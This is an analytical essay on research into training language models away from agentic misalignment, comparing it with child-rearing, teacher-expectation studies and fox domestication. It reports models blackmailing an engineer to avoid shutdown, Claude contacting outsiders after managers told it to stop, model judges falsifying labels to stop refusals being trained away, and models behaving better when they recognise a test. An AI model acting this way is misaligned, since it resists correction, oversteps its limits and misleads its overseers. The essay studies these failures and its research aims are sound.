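In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes did something seriously wrong in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Researchers call this *agentic misalignment* because the model is acting as an agent, with tools such as email, and not only chatting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to get rid of it.

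As an obvious first remedy, the researchers had Claude write scenarios much like the test dilemmas, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. The average misalignment rate across three dilemmas (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next they generated new responses to this kind of scenario with extra instructions in place, such as to work transparently within society's rules and to admit uncertainty about the right course. They removed the instructions before training. The assistant still refused to do wrong, but it more often discussed its values while refusing. Training on these responses cut misalignment to about 3%. (The model's private reasoning was switched off throughout, so the "reasons" here are explanations that a user could read.)

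The third dataset looked much less like the test. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more often without human approval. The assistant suggests several ways to respond faster but leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment on the test dilemmas |
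|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour than the models trained on either set of test-like scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

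### What the ablations isolate

To write the advice data, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it, answered it under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution (a document on how Claude should think and behave), and rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution provided. Kutasov and colleagues ran *ablations*, which remove one part of a procedure to see how much it contributed. Misalignment was 2%, within the margin of error, when they skipped revising the question, and 19% when they skipped rewriting the answer.

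So nearly all of the benefit depended on the final rewrite. But a rewrite can change an answer's conclusion, tone and accuracy as well as its reasons, and the ablation doesn't separate these. The comparison between the two sets of refusals comes closer to isolating the reasons, because the assistant makes the right choice in both. When the team cut the sets to 8,000 transcripts each, the measurements it repeated gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

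Even that comparison does not fully isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the plain refusals contained some reasons too. In one published example, the assistant declines to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. The plain refusals were also similar to what the model already tended to write, and, as with inoculation prompting, training changes a model less when it was already likely to give those answers. The extra instructions may have helped partly by producing answers the model would not otherwise have written.

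Another result fits this explanation. Training reduced misalignment more when an instruction to be ruthless came before the good answers, apparently because the instruction made good behaviour less likely and so left more for the training to correct. To find out how much the reasons contribute, researchers could have someone else write firm refusals that give no reasons but are just as unlike the model's usual answers.

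### The same cheeses, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave models the explanations before the examples. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model reads synthetic documents that discuss its *model spec*, the developer's written description of how the model should behave.

The simplest experiment used two copies of an open model with 8 billion weights. One was trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both were then fine-tuned on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.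 Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

The method also reduced agentic misalignment. Li and colleagues wrote a spec, drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence, that explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model should distrust arguments that its ends justify its means. The documents plus ordinary fine-tuning cut misalignment from 68% to 5% in one open model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone reduced it nearly as much. Fine-tuning on examples that included step-by-step reasoning, but without the documents, left misalignment at 48% and 14%. For the second model, the advantage of using the documents disappeared with enough reasoned examples, because both methods brought misalignment close to zero.

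Another of their experiments comes closest so far to testing Hoffman's contrast on models. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. One only stated the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one broke them down into many detailed rules. The last two were equally long, and the training data for all three had the same number of tokens. Both the explanations and the extra rules reduced misalignment.

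Explanations did have an advantage on one fault, in which a model misuses its own safety policy to justify doing harm. With five bare rules, this appeared in 20% of cases in the first model and 6% in the second. Explanations reduced it to 2% and 0%, and extra rules to 12% and 2%. This is some support for giving reasons, but adding more detailed rules also produced a better model than the five rules alone.

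### Raising a model on good examples

Aydin and colleagues would start much earlier, with the pretraining text, because they think post-training may be too late to instil robust values. They would recast the text as one person's experience. They would also add scenes in which that person is a student, friend or family member, because they believe people learn empathy and trust by taking part in social life rather than watching it. An existing, well-behaved model would do the rewriting, and a new model would be trained only on the result.

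Their picture of childhood differs from Hoffman's. They point out that children may become decent without anyone spelling out the rules, whereas inductive discipline depends on explaining what an act did to someone. In one of their sample scenes, a grandfather does give a reason for being kind, but he appeals to self-interest by saying that other people will be kind in return. A model that predicts a scripted conversation takes part in it only in the sense that one speaker is called "I".

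In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler idea. They trained two models on ordinary web text plus synthetic articles, stories and lectures about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved well in one model's synthetic texts and badly in the other's. They trained a third model on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens.

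The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the team held out the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread to them.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
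| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and did more than removing all discussion of AI. They often described an AI that considered the wrong action and explained why it chose the right one, so they gave reasons as well as a model to follow. Their effect lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

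The documents about bad AI had no such lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. A parent who thinks that bad books produce bad children would not have expected this result. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

Starting early hardly mattered either. Some models were trained on the good documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training, and on about a tenth of the quantity. After post-training, they chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models trained on such documents throughout. This counts against the claim that values must be there from the first token, but it doesn't refute the whole proposal, because nobody tested rewriting the web as one person's life.

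Aydin and colleagues also expected early values to make it harder for "evil personas" to develop. Tice and colleagues found that their good documents didn't protect a model against emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow from narrow bad training.

The models were small and answered two-option questions, which is very different from running a company's email. The team had the resources for only one training run per main condition, and they didn't try the reward training that leading developers now use.

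### What teachers expect of pupils

Tice and colleagues call their result *self-fulfilling* alignment, which recalls research on schools. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) reports an experiment in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson randomly chose about a fifth of the pupils at a Californian elementary school and told teachers that a test had shown these pupils were about to make unusual intellectual gains. By the end of the school year, those pupils' IQ scores had risen by about four points more than their classmates', or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Nearly all of the advantage was in the first two grades.

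Critics attacked the IQ tests, which gave implausible scores for some of the youngest children, and later studies found smaller effects. Stephen Raudenbush (1984) reviewed 18 experiments and found that giving teachers false information affected pupils mainly when the teachers did not yet know the class. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber (2005) concluded from 35 years of research that teachers' expectations are self-fulfilling, but that their correlation with pupils' results is usually only 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of that size accounts for 1% to 4% of the variation in results. They also found that the effects tend to fade and that expectations often predict results simply because teachers judge their pupils accurately.

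Good documents had a large effect in the pretraining experiment, whereas this research would have led someone to expect a small one. Before post-training, adding the documents late had a larger effect than adding them early, although the research might have suggested that they work best early, when there is little other evidence about the character.

The mechanism is different too. A teacher who expects more of a pupil may give that pupil harder work, more time to answer and more encouragement, which can have an effect even if the pupil never learns what the teacher expects. Tice's models learned from the documents themselves, not from being treated differently because of what the documents said. A closer comparison would be a child who reads many stories about children like herself and acts as they do. "Self-fulfilling" describes the outcome of both effects but not their causes. Because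 the causes differ, the small effects in schools are almost no evidence of how large the effect should be in a model.

### What the model expects of its character

The child-rearing finding resembles the results on giving reasons, and Hoffman's theory could have suggested the same experiments, but nobody seems to have used either to predict the results. Kutasov and colleagues describe the success of the advice data as surprising. They expected their later training on documents about the constitution to work, because the documents would teach the model what the assistant is like and change what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave.

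His theory also fits the details poorly. In inductive discipline, an adult tells a child how the child's own act affected a victim. The instructions that produced Anthropic's best refusals stressed transparency, honesty and respect for established rules, and did not mention victims. In the advice data, the model hasn't done anything wrong and is explaining the matter to someone else, which is more like asking an older child to teach a younger one. No one has shown that models have a counterpart to guilt, either.

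The rival explanation comes from the persona selection model, in which training changes what the network expects of the assistant character. A refusal without a reason is weak evidence about that character. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to be principled or merely cautious, and a principled character would refuse in 95% of the training scenarios and a cautious one in 90%. One refusal then raises the probability that the assistant is principled from 50% to only 51%. If a principled character would give a thoughtful moral reason 60% of the time and a cautious one 10%, a single refusal with such a reason raises that probability from 50% to 86%.

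The same arithmetic can explain the cheese experiment. Let $A$ be a character who values affordable things, $U$ one who values American things, and $N$ one with no wider values behind its taste in cheese. Suppose that reading the documents about affordability gives these probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.68, and that the characters would show the cheese preferences with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. After the fine-tuning,

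$$P(A\mid\text{cheese})=\frac{0.30\times0.9}{0.30\times0.9+0.02\times0.9+0.68\times0.1}\approx0.76.$$

The documents alone give 0.30. Without them, if $A$ and $U$ both start at 0.02, the cheese examples give about 0.14. These figures are invented, but they show why documents and examples could have a much larger effect together than separately, as Li and colleagues found.

Other evidence favours this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Unlike a child's conscience, a network's predictions about a character might well depend on the character's name. Training on fictional stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a large set of such stories and documents about the constitution reduced the rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement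 from documents about the constitution persisted through later reward training.

Psychology did shape some of these stories. Anthropic had the characters set healthy boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in hard conversations, hoping that the assistant would generalise as a psychologically healthy person does. Anthropic was using a comparison with human development to choose an experiment. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the focus on psychological health mattered, but allow that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have been enough.

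The character explanation implies that training on stated reasons can't by itself determine whether the network learns a principled character or one who hides bad aims, because both would write the same admirable reasons. Models trained on the constitution also hadn't fully taken on the new character. They still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

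### What the training left unsolved

Claude Opus 4.5, which had the improved training, had a 0% failure rate on the original agentic misalignment tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then searched for new failures in simulated workplaces and found several. In one simulation, Opus 4.5 raised a concern with managers that its company was misreporting a safety result. After they told it to drop the matter, it tried to contact outsiders. When the system blocked this, it gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a question for a chat channel shared with researchers at other AI companies.

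They also had Claude models judge whether the assistant in another model's transcript had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the assistant had refused on moral grounds to do something, such as help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The judges' instructions added that developers would use transcripts with this label to train such refusals away. With these instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the instructions said instead that the "compliant" label would have this effect, it was wrong 3% of the time. Some judges wrote in their reasoning that the honest label would be "non-compliant" and then gave the label "compliant".

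Defining the labels more strictly reduced the problem, as did adding a third option, to decline. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had that option with the original definition, it still gave the wrong label 27% of the time. Anthropic's constitution allows a model to object openly or refuse a task, but not to falsify the answer.

These failures differ from blackmail for self-preservation because the models were acting on moral concerns. Parents who teach a child to act on conscience should expect some disobedience, so the comparison with child-rearing might have prompted someone to look for this. The comparison doesn't show that training on reasons caused the false labels, and Lynch and colleagues didn't compare models trained with and without reasons. Other companies' models mislabelled far less often, but the team had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

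The older success is also in some doubt. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios close to the test, so the figure may not apply to models that learned from advice and documents. But inductive discipline is meant to make a child behave well when nobody is checking, and a model's score of zero on a test it recognises can't show that the model would do the same.

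### Judging reasons and reading by the six questions

The case for explaining rules to children is only moderate on the first two questions, whether the finding is secure and whether its cause is known. Parents probably have some effect, but children's temperament influences both the discipline they receive and how they respond to it. The research on pupils is stronger evidence of causation because experimenters assigned the expectations at random, but the effect is small.

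Both comparisons are weakest at the intermediate step between cause and effect. In Hoffman's theory of inductive discipline, that step is the child's concern for the victim. To look for a counterpart in AI training, researchers could train models on refusals that cite only harm to others and compare them with models trained on equally thoughtful refusals that cite rules or the assistant's integrity. Hoffman's theory implies that the first kind of refusal should generalise better. If all the reasons work equally well, the character explanation is enough. For pupils, the intermediate step is that the teacher treats them differently, and the pretraining experiment had no teacher.

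The comparison also adds little to a forecast, because there was already a good reason to expect richer answers to teach a model more than bare refusals. Suppose someone in 2025 gave a 50% chance that adding reasons would at least halve the remaining misalignment. If the mechanism in children had a 20% chance of carrying over to models, and carrying over would make that result 80% likely, the comparison would have raised the forecast by $0.2\times(0.8-0.5)=0.06$. A forecaster today can instead start from the measurements on Claude and the open models.

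## Breeding for tameness and training for good behaviour

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes only for tameness towards people. He suspected that wolves had become dogs in much the same way, and that the white patches and drooping ears of many domestic animals were side effects of selection for tameness. People now cite his foxes and dogs as a reason to expect friendly AI, and also as a warning that training will change models in ways nobody intended.

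### Forty years of foxes

*Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes how Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, an experimenter offered each cub food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the team graded them. The lowest class fled or bit, the middle class put up with handling, and the top class wagged their tails and whined at people. By the 1990s, the team let only 4% or 5% of males and about 20% of females breed. The team gave the foxes no training and little human company, so that any tameness would come from their genes.

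In the sixth generation, the team had to add an "elite" class for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. Elite foxes made up 18% of cubs in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70% to 80% of the population after 30 to 35 generations. The experiment had reached 58 generations by early 2017, according to Trut in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

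The foxes' development changed too. Ordinary cubs begin to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks, but the tame cubs began at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to bond with people. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting level of stress hormones was just over half that of a control group, and it later halved again.

White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter legs or misaligned jaws. The tame foxes' snouts also tended to be shorter and wider than those of ordinary farm foxes, and the males' skulls had become more like the females'. The team had not selected for any of these traits. Most of them were rare, however, and according to Trut they occurred at rates between a few animals in 100 and a few in 10,000.

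### Why selecting one trait moves others

Geneticists predict the effect of selection with the *breeder's equation*,

$$R=h^2S.$$

$S$ is the difference between the average of the animals chosen as parents and the average of the whole population. The heritability $h^2$ is the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. $R$ is how far the average moves in the next generation.

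Trut's team estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how foxes reacted to an experimenter. If tameness follows a normal curve, the tamest 5% of males are on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the tamest 20% of females 1.40. The average for the parents is 1.73, so

$$R=0.35\times1.73\approx0.61.$$

At that rate, after five generations the average fox would be tamer than about 99.9% of the founders. Actual progress was probably slower, because selection reduces variation and these strict selection fractions come from later years.

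Selecting for one trait, $X$, can also change another trait, $Y$. The formula for this *correlated response* is

$$CR_Y=i\,h_X\,h_Y\,r_A\,\sigma_Y,$$

where $i$ is the strength of selection in standard deviations, $h_X$ and $h_Y$ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of $Y$. The genetic correlation $r_A$ measures how far the inherited influences on the two traits go together. Suppose that shortness of snout has a heritability of 0.5 and a genetic correlation of 0.2 with tameness. Then each generation's snouts shorten by

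$$1.73\times0.59\times0.71\times0.2\approx0.14$$

standard deviations, although nobody is measuring snouts. If the correlation were −0.2, they would lengthen by the same amount, and if it were zero they wouldn't change. Nothing about tameness itself tells a breeder which of these will happen.

One source of genetic correlation is *pleiotropy*, in which a single genetic variant affects several traits. In 2014 Wilkins and colleagues used pleiotropy to explain the *domestication syndrome*, the set of features that domestic animals seem to share. They hypothesized that breeders who select calm animals may be selecting embryos in which fewer *neural crest cells* form or reach their destinations. These cells form along the embryo's developing spinal cord and then migrate around the body. Some become pigment cells, some help build the face and jaws, and some become part of the adrenal glands, which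 produce stress hormones. Animals with fewer of these cells would have weaker stress responses, smaller jaws, and white patches where pigment cells never arrived. This fits well with Trut's finding that in foxes with a gene for white markings, the cells that produce pigment start to reach the affected areas about two days late.

A correlation can also arise through *linkage*, when separate genes lie so close together on a chromosome that animals usually inherit them together. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, cite chicken crosses in which several domestication traits at first seemed to come from the same stretches of DNA. Further generations of breeding separated the traits, so they had neighbouring genes rather than a shared one. Sometimes the selected trait itself causes the other change. For example, stress can stop captive foxes from breeding,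 so calmer foxes may have a longer breeding season.

### Foxes from Prince Edward Island

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the experiment's foxes to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes for fur since the 1880s. Many accounts say instead that the experiment began with wild foxes. A Canadian promoter supplied 65 pairs to start the Soviet industry in 1928. Old photographs show Canadian farm foxes eating from people's hands, and some had white patches or a floppy ear. Farmers had bred for white markings. *Missing history of a modern domesticate* (2024), which Trut co-wrote, also places the start of captive fox breeding in Atlantic Canada.

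Lord and colleagues proposed three tests for whether a trait is a side effect of selection for tameness. The trait should appear, or quickly become more common, when selection starts. It should be significantly more common in the selected population than in an unselected one. Within the selected population, tamer animals should be more likely to have it. They found no trait that passed all three tests.

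| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The foxes' Canadian origin disproves the claim that wild foxes turned into dogs within a few decades, but it doesn't rule out a correlated response. Selection works on existing variation, and a few white-patched foxes among the founders would have supplied it. The difference between 1% and 12% still needs an explanation.

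The missing evidence on the third test is a bigger problem, because without it the difference could be due to chance. Only a few males breed in each generation, so a very tame male that happened to have white patches would spread them through his many descendants, even if the patches had nothing to do with tameness. Trut's team did bring in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding, which would also have limited this effect. Lord and colleagues add that the experimenters could see each fox's coat while judging its behaviour, and may have unconsciously favoured the ones that looked like dogs.

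Several biologists defended the syndrome. In *Straw Foxes*, Zeder (2020) replied that signs of the syndrome in the founding foxes can't be evidence against its existence. That is fair, since the Canadian foxes were already partly domesticated. But their breeders also selected for white markings, so the founders aren't evidence that tameness caused the markings either. In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, Dominic Wright and colleagues accepted some of the points about the foxes' history but called the three tests too restrictive. They would define the syndrome by what domestic animals have in common, whatever the cause, and they list changes in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered that many of the comparisons behind that list use the wrong wild relative. The only change they accept as universal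 is increased tameness, which is part of what people mean by a domestic animal.

The neural crest explanation is in more doubt than the syndrome. Johnsson and colleagues believe that domestic animals share a small core of changes, but they reject the neural crest as the common cause. Studies of several domestic species have found signs of selection near genes involved in the neural crest, but these genes also have other functions. One identified in rabbits helps to maintain stem cells and inhibits the formation of neural crest cells. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) proposes that domestic animals changed in similar ways because captivity changed how they all reproduced. For instance, males no longer had to fight for mates, and females had more food and fewer predators.

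Evidence from other species is mixed. According to *The domestication of the larynx*, researchers who bred rats for tameness also saw changes in physiology and brain chemistry that they hadn't selected for. But Lord and colleagues report that in rats bred this way, white spotting isn't inherited together with tameness. *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs* found that a dog's pigmentation doesn't predict its level of the stress hormone cortisol. Both sides accept that breeding made the foxes much tamer, but they haven't settled whether tameness brought the changes in appearance with it, and if so, how.

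### Friendly dogs and orange tigers

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the example of contraception to argue that an AI won't want what its developers trained it to want. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* responds with the example of dog breeding. Breeders chose which behaviour to favour, and many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. AI developers also choose what to favour, and gradient descent adjusts behaviour more precisely than breeding does. The essay therefore concludes that carefully trained models might turn out even better than dogs.

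The evidence about dogs is good, but dogs are less capable than their owners and depend on them for food. The essay concedes that superintelligent dogs might replace humanity with owners they liked better. It also says that developers can select for any behaviour they want, which overstates their control. Developers can reward only what they can recognise, and models often exploit the difference between what developers want and what they reward.

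Boudry and Friederich argue more cautiously in *The Selfish Machine?*, which responds to Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks expected selfish AI because AI systems vary, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. He argued that these are the minimal conditions for natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich answer that livestock and pets meet the same conditions, yet even fierce competition can favour docility when people with foresight decide which animals breed. They conclude only that competition between AI systems needn't produce selfishness, and one docile domestic species is enough to support that. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

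A shorter version at Human Progress says that most dog breeds are friendly because breeders select ruthlessly against aggression, and that people usually kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least stop it from breeding. This selection works because a bite is easy to notice and the owner can usually still respond. An AI company might miss a subtle failure, and might be unable to correct a serious enough one.

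Pessimists use domestication too. The blog post *AI is not trained, it is domesticated* argues that breeding for tameness gave animals floppy ears and smaller teeth that nobody had bred for, so rewarding AI systems for answers that sound kind must also be selecting for things we can't see. It suggests that "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that chatbots seem to encourage, may be an early example. But a chatbot that agrees with a deluded user may be doing what its training rewarded, if users gave high ratings to answers that agreed with them. That would be a fault in what developers selected for, so floppy ears, which nobody selected for, are a poor parallel.

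Another pessimistic argument compares AI training to the evolution of the tiger's coat. Its orange stands out to humans in a green forest, but prey such as deer can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for deer to see but did nothing to hide them from animals with better colour vision. By analogy, training will make an AI behave well wherever developers look and leave its behaviour free to vary elsewhere. Critics reply that neural networks tend to learn simple rules that fit their training data, so their behaviour elsewhere isn't arbitrary. The tiger example shows that passing a test reveals little about traits the test can't detect, but not that those traits will be dangerous. Predicting danger would require specifying which simple rule the network is likely to learn.

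### Selecting genomes and adjusting a network

Breeders select genes, and the animals that inherit them still have to grow up and learn, whereas gradient descent directly changes the network that will act. AI development is more like breeding when a company trains several versions of a model and releases the one that does best on its tests. But the company usually has far fewer candidates than the fox breeders did, and it can keep training the version it chooses.

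This difference weakens the argument from dogs. Breeding in the fox experiment changed when cubs became fearful, and so how long they had to get used to people. Trut thought that the foxes would become fully doglike only through close contact with people. A friendly dog is likewise a product of both breeding and upbringing, and hand-raised wolves show that upbringing alone isn't enough. Someone who argues that training will make AI friendly because breeding made dogs friendly has left out the role of upbringing.

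Both processes do depend on what they start with. Belyaev's foxes changed quickly, partly because their ancestors were already used to people. When his institute tried to domesticate wild river otters, few bred in captivity, and the team gave up. Post-training also starts with a network that can already write what a helpful assistant would say, because of its pretraining. In both cases, fast progress towards good behaviour may be due more to the starting point than to the method.

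Pope's argument against inferences from evolution depends on the same two levels. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* describes the prediction he disputes, that AI abilities will explode as human abilities did. The reasoning is that evolution built brains that learned far faster than genomes could change, so gradient descent should build something inside a network that improves far faster than gradient descent can improve it. Pope replied that culture had kept what people learned from being lost when they died, a problem AI training never had.

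*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* objects that this account misrepresents evolutionary history. Animals were passing on some of what they learned long before there were people. Young songbirds, for example, learn their songs from adults. If passing on knowledge wasn't new, something else must help to explain why human abilities grew so quickly, and we can't assume that AI lacks it. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to Pope's rule that we shouldn't use evolution as evidence at all once we can explain what happened. It argues that this rule, applied consistently, would exclude most arguments from past cases.

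The objection about history is the stronger one. Pope's rule requires us to know the whole cause, and the history of culture makes it doubtful that we do. His argument still shows that a sudden jump in human abilities is weak evidence for a jump in AI, but not that AI will improve gradually, since a jump could have other causes.

His objection also does little to weaken the warning about side effects. The warning applies as long as the behaviour developers train and the behaviour they ignore share some causes, however many levels the process has.

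### Side effects in a network

We can work out the equivalent of a correlated response in a neural network. Let $X$ measure the behaviour that training rewards and $Y$ measure some other behaviour, both of which depend on the same weights. A small training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta\nabla X$, where $\nabla X$ is the direction that increases $X$ fastest. The change in the other behaviour is then approximately

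$$\Delta Y\approx\eta\,\nabla X\cdot\nabla Y.$$

In a network with two weights, a step size of 0.1 and $\nabla X=(1,2)$, the rewarded behaviour X rises by $0.1\times(1+4)=0.5$. If $\nabla Y=(2,1)$, an unrewarded behaviour Y also rises, by $0.1\times(2+2)=0.4$. If $\nabla Y=(2,-1)$, Y stays the same, and if $\nabla Y=(-2,-1)$, it falls by 0.4. The product $\nabla X\cdot\nabla Y$ has the same role as the genetic correlation. Researchers can calculate it for any behaviour they can express as a number the network computes, but it only works for small steps because the gradients change during training.

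Selecting for visible behaviour has side effects when traits share causes. The foxes illustrate this vividly, but it also follows from the mathematics of training, so a developer who understands gradient descent already has a better reason to believe it.

The foxes don't help predict which side effects a model will have. A network has no neural crest, and the causes its traits share come from its design and training data. When training on insecure code made models malicious in other ways, for example, the side effects followed associations in human writing. The foxes also give no reason to assume that side effects will be bad, since one side effect of breeding them was lower stress.

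### Darwin's more modest claim

Darwin claimed only slight support from his analogy with domestic breeding, though he had good reason to think that breeding and natural selection shared a mechanism. Wild animals vary and pass on their differences, and more are born than can survive, so each part of the breeder's work has a natural counterpart. He also used the analogy to support the general conclusion that selection could change species. It would have been far less useful for predicting what a particular species would become.

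The warning about side effects is similarly general and does well on most of the six questions. Its cause is known, and researchers can calculate the counterpart of that cause in networks. The warning fails only on whether the prediction was unlikely without the analogy, so it adds almost nothing to a forecast. The more specific claim, that selection for kindness brings a fixed set of hidden traits, fails on the first question because biologists disagree about whether this happens in foxes.

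The hopeful argument starts from the secure finding that steady selection for friendly behaviour usually produces more of it. Selection for tameness has worked in foxes and rats, and *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci* describes it in the wild ancestor of the chicken. These species are different enough to support the general claim. Reward training should have the same effect on a model, as its update rule already implies. But agreement among foxes, rats and birds can't raise confidence that friendliness would last in AI systems more capable than people, because no breeder has worked with animals that capable. Christiano's imagined breeding of humans is closer to the case he cares about, but nobody has observed the result.

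Darwin also distinguished deliberate breeding from *unconscious selection*, in which people change a population without meaning to. Reward training can likewise change a model in unintended ways when raters mean to choose helpful answers but tend to prefer flattering ones.

AI researchers could use Lord's three tests to look for such effects. They would start several training runs from one pretrained model, reward friendliness in some and, as a control, a neutral skill in others, and measure other behaviours chosen in advance. They would check whether each behaviour changed when friendliness training began, whether it became more common than in the control runs, and whether the friendliest models showed it most. To rule out chance, they can repeat the experiment from identical weights, whereas the fox breeders could not rerun theirs from the same founding animals.
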